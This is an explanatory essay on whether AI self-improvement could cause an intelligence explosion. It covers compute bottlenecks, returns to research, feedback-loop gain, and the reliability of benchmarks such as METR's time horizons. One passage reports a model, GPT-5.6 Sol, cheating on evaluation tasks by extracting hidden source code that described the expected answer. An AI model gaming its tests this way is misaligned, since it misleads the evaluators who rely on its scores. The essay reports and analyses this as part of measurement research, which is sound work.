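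Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs drivers and cars, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is well above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

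In Whitfill and Wu's main model, labour could easily replace computing power, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In their second model, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on leading AI models, labour could barely replace computing power (σ was close to 0), so more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The models lead to opposite conclusions even though both use the history of the same four companies. Whitfill and Wu say that limited data on wages and research computing weaken their analysis.

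The main uncertainty is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve these predictions. AI could also choose experiments better. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. An AI that chose twice as well would find ten improvements a month with the same chips. But even an AI that chose perfectly would find only 100, a twentyfold gain. Any further gain would require better ideas, experiments that use less computing power, or more chips.

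Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a loop in which computing power for experiments stays constant while AI research labour grows with each improvement in software. Progress in the model speeds up or slows down depending mainly on how much improvement each increase in research effort brings. An explosion is still possible in this model with a limited supply of chips, but only if labour can make up for the shortage.

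Experiments and training also take time. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can sometimes improve an existing model instead of training a new one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that performance can become infinite in a finite time, as it did for Yudkowsky's chip engineers, only if the time for each round quickly approaches zero.

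A minimum time per round rules out the most extreme equations, but growth could still be fast enough to look like an explosion. Suppose each round takes three months and the gain doubles each time, from a factor of 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Performance rises about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second. This is faster than exponential growth, even though the rounds never get shorter.

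### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of whether AI research labour could sustain an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In those models, some number of first-year students could do the work of the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

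With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, an intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. Efficiency gains alone let AI get through its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them.

The model gives a more general version of Amdahl's law. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and has unlimited computing power, research can go faster by at most

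1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If σ is 0, the limit at α = 0.9 is 10, the same as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 370. If tasks can partly replace one another, the work that people still do matters much less than Amdahl's law suggests.

Tadepalli asks how many times efficiency and the limit in the formula each double when total research effort doubles. Progress keeps speeding up only if both numbers are above 1. To measure efficiency gains, he combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, just above the required 1.

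He measured capability by METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to better software. He used the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The limit doubles about 3.45 times for each doubling of research effort, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

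The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Capability grew fast enough in 85% of them, but efficiency did so in only 56%, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Someone who tracked only the time horizon would therefore miss the part of the process that is more likely to fail. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of runs in the fastest fifth that had one.

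Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability that an explosion will happen. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments need, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the result is too optimistic. It may be too pessimistic in other ways, because in the model AI never automates all research, and the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better research judgement than any person. The capability estimate also assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and that METR's tasks resemble the work inside AI companies. If real research is messier than those tasks, capability could be a tighter constraint than it appears.

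### Diminishing returns

In fields from agriculture to drug development, researchers have needed more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. AI researchers have already found some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Lambert cites a stronger version of this argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that intelligence becomes harder to understand as science learns more about it. The supporting evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. However, patents are a rough measure of discovery, and these figures describe human inventors, who did not become more intelligent with each invention.

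Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI itself has diminishing returns, so AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their current pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If so, a steady trend could mean that AI's help is only making up for the growing difficulty of the work. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a loop gain k of about 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would add only 11 to 25% to the value of each improvement.

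Naam took his model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that two researchers at METR (2026) wrote with seven other economists. The paper presents a series of simple models of how AI might speed up AI research. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, found the essay cogent but said it "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions".

Naam's figure describes a loop that still includes people, which is the main problem with using it as a forecast. In the Amdahl example, moving from 90% to full automation made the feedback about twelve times stronger. If everything else stayed the same, that would raise a k of 0.1 to 1.2, enough for an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite more favourable estimates for fully automated research. These put the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles,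 between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress speeds up when r is above 1. The estimates come from periods when people did the research, and they rest on the assumption that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. Naam could therefore be right that today's loop is far too weak to sustain itself, even if a fully automated loop would be strong enough.

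## How well today's tests measure today's systems

Any forecast of a self-improving AI must start from a measurement of existing models. Tadepalli, for example, based his estimate of AI's growing capability on METR's time horizon. An error in the measurement will make the forecast wrong even if its account of self-improvement is right.

This error matters more if its size changes over time. A test that always makes models look three times as capable as they are overstates their ability but still measures its growth rate correctly. But if the exaggeration doubles in a year when the measured time horizon quadruples, the real time horizon has only doubled, and extrapolating from the test results would predict far too much progress.

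### Why a score can be too low

Evaluators often fail to get a model's best performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods such as giving a model tools, better prompts or a scaffold, and estimates how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

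The scaffold still made a large difference in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold meant for any company's models and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The standard scaffold is fairer for comparing companies, and OpenAI's may contain help that suits this test. But a self-improving system would presumably run in the best scaffold its developer had, or write a better one itself, so the lower score could badly understate its starting level.

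Small token budgets have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The personal blog monkfrom.earth reports that two leading models were still getting further after 100 million tokens, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "What we're seeing here is not the capability ceiling." When AISI estimated cyber time horizons in February 2026, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth as much. It found that the horizons doubled every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that projection.

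Some tests leave little or no room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. A better model could gain at most two points on the first and none on the second.

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR can find the point where a model's success rate crosses 50% only if it has tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned in its public record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

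Public results also lag behind companies' internal models. In August 2026, OpenAI described an upcoming model, Astra, whose early results were so strong that the company couldn't rule out its highest level of cyber risk. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, the internal model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long.

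### Why a score can be too high

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. The research organization Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that top Epoch's index of general capability.

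Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the test overstates how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are.

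Part of this gap may come from measuring task length by different people's speed. An employee who knows the code will finish a task sooner than an outside tester, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it means Naam's ratios reflect differences in who sets the task length as well as in the kind of work.

Leaked questions can also raise a score. If a test's questions and answers appear online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then answer from memory. Suppose two models have memorized the answers to 20% of the questions. A model that would otherwise get half of the questions right scores 60%, and one that would otherwise get 90% right scores 92%. The leak raises the weaker model's score more, so it also makes progress look slower than it is.

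Even if the questions stay secret, a company can train its models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argued that a company might do this without meaning to. In 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, and their topics were public. In a January 2026 post for METR, a main author of its original paper raised the more general problem that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overstating real-world performance, a test would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

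A model can also cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as successes overstates the model's ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

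### METR's November 2026 study

METR addressed some of these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its mostly software-based set. On tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

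This is much faster than METR first estimated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon was about 50 minutes and doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of the actual figure. The trend had fitted six years of data but failed within 20 months, while people were still running the research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

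The human times are a weak point. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of experience on average, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts. But paying people to spend days on a task is expensive, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the set it released in January 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates too.

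These errors affect the level of the time horizons much more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and so would the horizons of the best models.

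The new tasks also allow a rough check on a forecast. After seeing how Opus 4.6 did in February, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail about half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. A 27-hour horizon in November means that the best public models still failed nearly half of 24-hour tasks. Cotra may have expected too much from success on a nearly exhausted test, or the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length.

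METR thinks capabilities are getting harder to measure partly because the remaining weaknesses involve judgement, which no program can check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest and was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

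Ratings like these show that models are improving, but not how fast, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the study, said these tasks were "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This seriously limits predictions about a closed loop, because designing tests and judging arguments resemble the work that people still do in AI research. METR also tried to measure AI's effect on research directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

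A system working for months without people would probably need very high reliability, which is also hard to measure. The January post estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

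### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at all 50 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | About 14 |
| 99% | 61% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 693 |

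The model improves by only 4.9 points on a test of single steps, but it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a test of the whole task. The last column works like a time horizon, and it roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and their failures aren't independent. METR ran a GPT-5 agent six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, it should have succeeded some of the time on nearly all the tasks. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would succeed in all six on only about one task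 in 64. Some failures must come from a particular ability that the model lacks, and gaining that ability could turn repeated failure into repeated success.

Results on AISI's hardest simulated company network jumped in this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, while the two later models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

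The change looks less abrupt on tests with several levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on another set of security challenges. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. This is still a large improvement for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the ability that AISI measures with its hardest network.

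Counting partial progress can give earlier warning than counting only complete successes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Every earlier model would have scored zero if only complete successes counted. But AISI also counted steps, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

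The scale of a test can create a jump as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one very quickly, then take much longer to reach 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

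None of these jumps required a closed loop. People at OpenAI were still running the research that led from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, however much AI helped them. A sudden rise in a score therefore can't show on its own that a system has begun to improve itself. Finding out would require looking at how the developer made the new model.

Smooth progress on a test isn't reassuring either. Suppose that running a research project without people takes 50 steps, and evaluators test models on single steps. Over several generations, the score rises from 95% to 99.9%, which looks like a small change. But the chance that a model completes the whole project without help rises from 8% to 95%. AI systems could be about to start improving themselves without people, even though the test results show nothing unusual.

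## Predicting a closed loop from measurements made before it closes

Engineers often predict how a closed loop will behave by measuring its parts while the loop is still open. For example, before connecting a microphone to a nearby loudspeaker, an engineer can play a tone through the speaker and work out how strong it would be after one trip through the microphone and amplifier. If it would come back at 90% of its original strength, the sound in the closed loop will build up to ten times its original strength and stay there, but if it would come back at 110%, the system will howl. In the early 1930s, Felix Strecker at Siemens and Harry Nyquist at Bell Laboratories independently found a general way to tell from open-loop measurements whether a closed loop will be stable.

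These predictions depend on the parts working the same way once connected. A microphone does, but a self-improving AI changes its own parts. It is also hard to send a test signal round the AI's loop, because an improvement may take months to show up in the AI's successor, whereas sound goes round its loop in a fraction of a second. In a sound system, the returning signal can be measured directly, but AI evaluators mostly measure test scores rather than the improvement in research that has to come back.

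Engineers also have the advantage that most of the loops they build use negative feedback, which works against any change, as a thermostat does. If a device multiplies its input by G and engineers subtract its output from that input, the whole loop multiplies the input by G/(1 + G). That factor is 0.990 when G is 100 and 0.991 when G is 110, so a 10% error in measuring G hardly affects the prediction. Self-improvement is positive feedback, in which each change causes further change in the same direction, and this makes errors larger.

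### The total effect of one improvement

With a constant loop gain k, one unit of improvement leads to k more units on the first trip round the loop, those lead to k² on the next, and so on. The total effect T is

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without the 1, so kT = T − 1, and therefore

T = 1/(1 − k)

This holds only for k below 1. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the total has no limit.

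The table shows what happens to the prediction if someone measures k with an error of 0.05 in either direction.

| Measured k | Total if k is really 0.05 lower | Total if k is exact | Total if k is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | No limit |

When k is small, a rough measurement is good enough. Near 1, the same error covers everything from a tenfold effect to an explosion.

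In his paper for Forethought, Ord warns that measurements of AI are far too noisy to predict a loop's behaviour near the threshold. He adds that even an exact measurement would describe only the present, and that a loop may later strengthen or weaken enough to cross the threshold. Ord would count a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also want to know how the value had been changing and how short each round of the loop could become.

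### Returns to research

To predict k for a loop that doesn't exist yet, economists start from the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing down, even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and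 progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

The general rule follows from the definition of r. If software efficiency is proportional to

(total research effort)^r

then doubling it requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI supplies all the effort, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. The time for each doubling is therefore

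2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times the time for the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, then take the following times:

| r | Each doubling's time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months |
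| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |

The gap keeps widening. The next ten doublings would take another 12 months at r = 1.2 and about 70 years at r = 0.8.

Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson think the first doubling after full automation might take only a month. If so, AI software would become about 30 times better within a year at r = 0.7. They think the best AI systems were already improving about that fast, counting growth in computing power.

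The table assumes that twice as many researchers always get twice as much done. In practice, they may duplicate one another's work. The model that Chan and colleagues describe therefore splits r into two numbers:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is software quality, E is research effort, λ measures how well extra researchers add to progress at any one time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI supplies the effort, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. How sharply progress speeds up or slows down also depends on λ. The table uses λ = 1. With λ = ½, ten doublings take 47 months instead of 38 at r = 1.2, and 91 months instead of 148 at r = 0.8.

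If AI does all the research, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to research effort, which eventually makes the software a further r% better. The loop gain, k, therefore equals r when the loop is fully automated. While people still do most of the work, a 1% improvement in software might raise total research effort by only 0.1%, and k is then a tenth of r. A loop with r = 1.2 would have a k of 0.12 before it closed and 1.2 afterwards. Measuring k today would badly mislead a forecaster, but measuring r might not, because researchers can estimate r from work that people have done.

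### What human research says about r

Estimating r means comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled 14 times while total effort doubled 10 times, r would be 1.4.

This is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant case. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recognizer to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its 90% range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

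These figures are imperfect proxies. The image recognition estimate measures the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. Eth and Davidson answer that OpenAI found the two costs falling at almost the same rate in image recognition, with training costs halving every 16 months and running costs every 15. A count of authors also leaves out any change in the average researcher's ability.

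Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimate by judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements that developers make after training, such as better scaffolds, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities as well as lower costs. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They cut it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and a loop that improved only software would not have that growth. The ends of this range are the top and bottom rows of the table, so ten doublings could take anywhere from 20 months to five centuries. They put the chance of an explosion from software alone at 30% to 60%, if nobody prevents it.

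Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a later estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that progress would accelerate through software alone at about 50%, rising to about 75% if AI also designs the chips and about 90% if AI and robots build them too. The added loops are slower because new chip factories take years to build. These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might hold progress back.

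### The ceiling on software

No loop can keep r above 1 forever. Eth and Davidson expect that there is a best possible AI for any fixed set of chips. Once that AI was built, more research would achieve nothing and r would be 0.

Forethought has tried to estimate how far away this limit is in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Its summary puts the possible gain from software at about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion), while its detailed calculation gives about 12. If past relationships hold, 13 orders of magnitude would amount to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

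Forethought supposes that the first AI as able as the best people will need about 10²⁹ operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ by adulthood. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another seven for learning more efficiently than the brain does. The first five rest on rough estimates, but the brain is an existing example of a system that learns this efficiently. The other seven are mostly guesswork. In an online discussion, an author of a related Forethought paper said that he had asked various people how much further efficiency could go. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider.

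Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. If the first doubling took six months and r stayed constant, all 40 would take about four and a half years at r = 1.2, 20 years at r = 1, and about 2,700 years at r = 0.8. The ceiling therefore matters little in practice unless r is close to 1 or higher.

If r is higher, people would have little time to find out where the limit is. At r = 1.2, software would take about 47 months to improve by the five orders of magnitude needed to match the brain. The remaining seven orders of magnitude, a ten-million-fold improvement, would take less than eight months more. In reality, progress would slow near the limit, but the first 47 months of this model don't show whether another ten-million-fold improvement is still to come.

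### Calibrating a loop that still includes people

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the source of Naam's model, follows one improvement around the present loop rather than starting from full automation. More research effort produces better software, better software produces more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the loop gain. If it is above 1, AI progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

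They take r, the first link, to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models have gained about 4.5 points on it with each doubling of effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or add about 15% for each point.

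The last link is the least certain. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Productivity therefore grew 9% per point, compared with the required 15%, so k would be about 0.6.

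Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With these figures, the same calculation gives a k of about 0.14 to 0.28, not far from Naam's 0.1 to 0.2. The gain in research would also be smaller than the gain in individual productivity, since research needs computing power as well as labour.

But other inputs could push k the other way. The paper lists estimates of software progress from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but the last four points would have added about 19% each, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and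 colleagues do think the gain per point has been rising. Their calculation makes it likely that the loop wasn't sustaining itself on average over those 16 points, but it is weak evidence about the latest models.

A loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose a process has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Progress may be fast at first, but even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so the first measurements of a closed loop may come from the parts that improve most easily.

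They also distinguish the narrow abilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The loop depends only on the narrow ones. An AI could therefore become much better at improving software without becoming much better at anything else, although it might discover something, such as a better learning method, that helped with everything.

As evidence for an acceleration, the paper cites signs that AI has become more useful in research. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by AI and by people, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expected the models to be worth the cost, but not how much they achieved. The paper also cites forecasts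 from August 2025, in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

However, agents seem to use up the easy improvements quickly. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found the first gains cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem improved more steadily, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Progress may also need new data centres and data that AI can't produce for itself. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

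Another problem is that many past software improvements worked only, or mainly, in very large models. A company with a fixed number of chips might therefore run out of ways to use its new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on such methods because they expected more chips every year. An AI limited to the chips it had might look for other methods and find them. Past data can't show whether it would, because companies have never stopped adding chips.

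### Fast progress without self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold in a different way. His version of the loop gain is

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if developers could make full use of it. *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how much harder further progress becomes. *R* plays the same role as *k*, so improvements amplify themselves if *R* is above 1.

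Suppose an improvement could make research 30% more productive, 60% of this gain survives, and the next improvement is 20% harder to find. Then R is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.2, or 0.9. If the company reviews and installs the AI's work more efficiently, so that 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2. The company has then crossed the threshold with the same model, so tests of the model alone would have missed the change.

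In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R, because the company makes improvements faster but also uses up the easy ones faster. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A company could be improving its AI very quickly with R well below 1, while another could have just passed 1 without looking any different.

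How soon anyone would notice depends on the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however many researchers or chips the company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the delay or raise R.

Burtsev simulated the model with different strengths of feedback. He chose a starting speed that would produce general AI in 2050 without feedback, a date roughly in line with expert surveys. He placed superintelligence further along the same scale. He treats the results as illustrations because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

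| Strength of feedback | R at the start | Years to general AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 21 | 74 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 13 | 25 |
| Strong | 1.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Very strong | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5 |

The moderate case is the most useful one for judging forecasts. R starts at 0.75, so someone who measured it then would conclude that the loop couldn't sustain itself. But as the AI improves, more of its work survives the pipeline, and R rises to a peak of about 1.06. It then drops below 1 well before general AI arrives, because research keeps getting harder. This brief, barely detectable period above 1, together with the feedback before and after it, brings superintelligence forward by about 70 years.

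Measuring one company at a time could also give the wrong answer. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

### What the estimates assume

Using r to predict a closed loop assumes that r stays roughly the same as when people did the research, that AI effort can replace human effort, and that whatever researchers measure, such as training efficiency or a benchmark index, tracks the ability to do AI research.

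Yudkowsky's argument mainly conflicts with the idea that AI effort simply replaces human effort. In these models, a better AI is equivalent to more researchers. He expects a more intelligent AI to see improvements that no number of less intelligent researchers would find. If so, an r estimated from people is too low, because their brains stayed the same throughout.

Byrnes would reject a constant r. Past values of r measure how hard it was to improve methods researchers already had, and he expects a new learning algorithm to make further improvement suddenly easy. Burtsev's model allows for this, since a breakthrough can move the limit further away and raise R at once. But the model can't predict when a breakthrough will come or how large it will be.

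Forecasts that current trends will continue depend on all three assumptions being at least roughly true. Christiano's version is safer than most, because if AI takes over research gradually, forecasters can measure the loop again each year and correct their estimates. Remeasuring helps less if the last few per cent of the work matter most.

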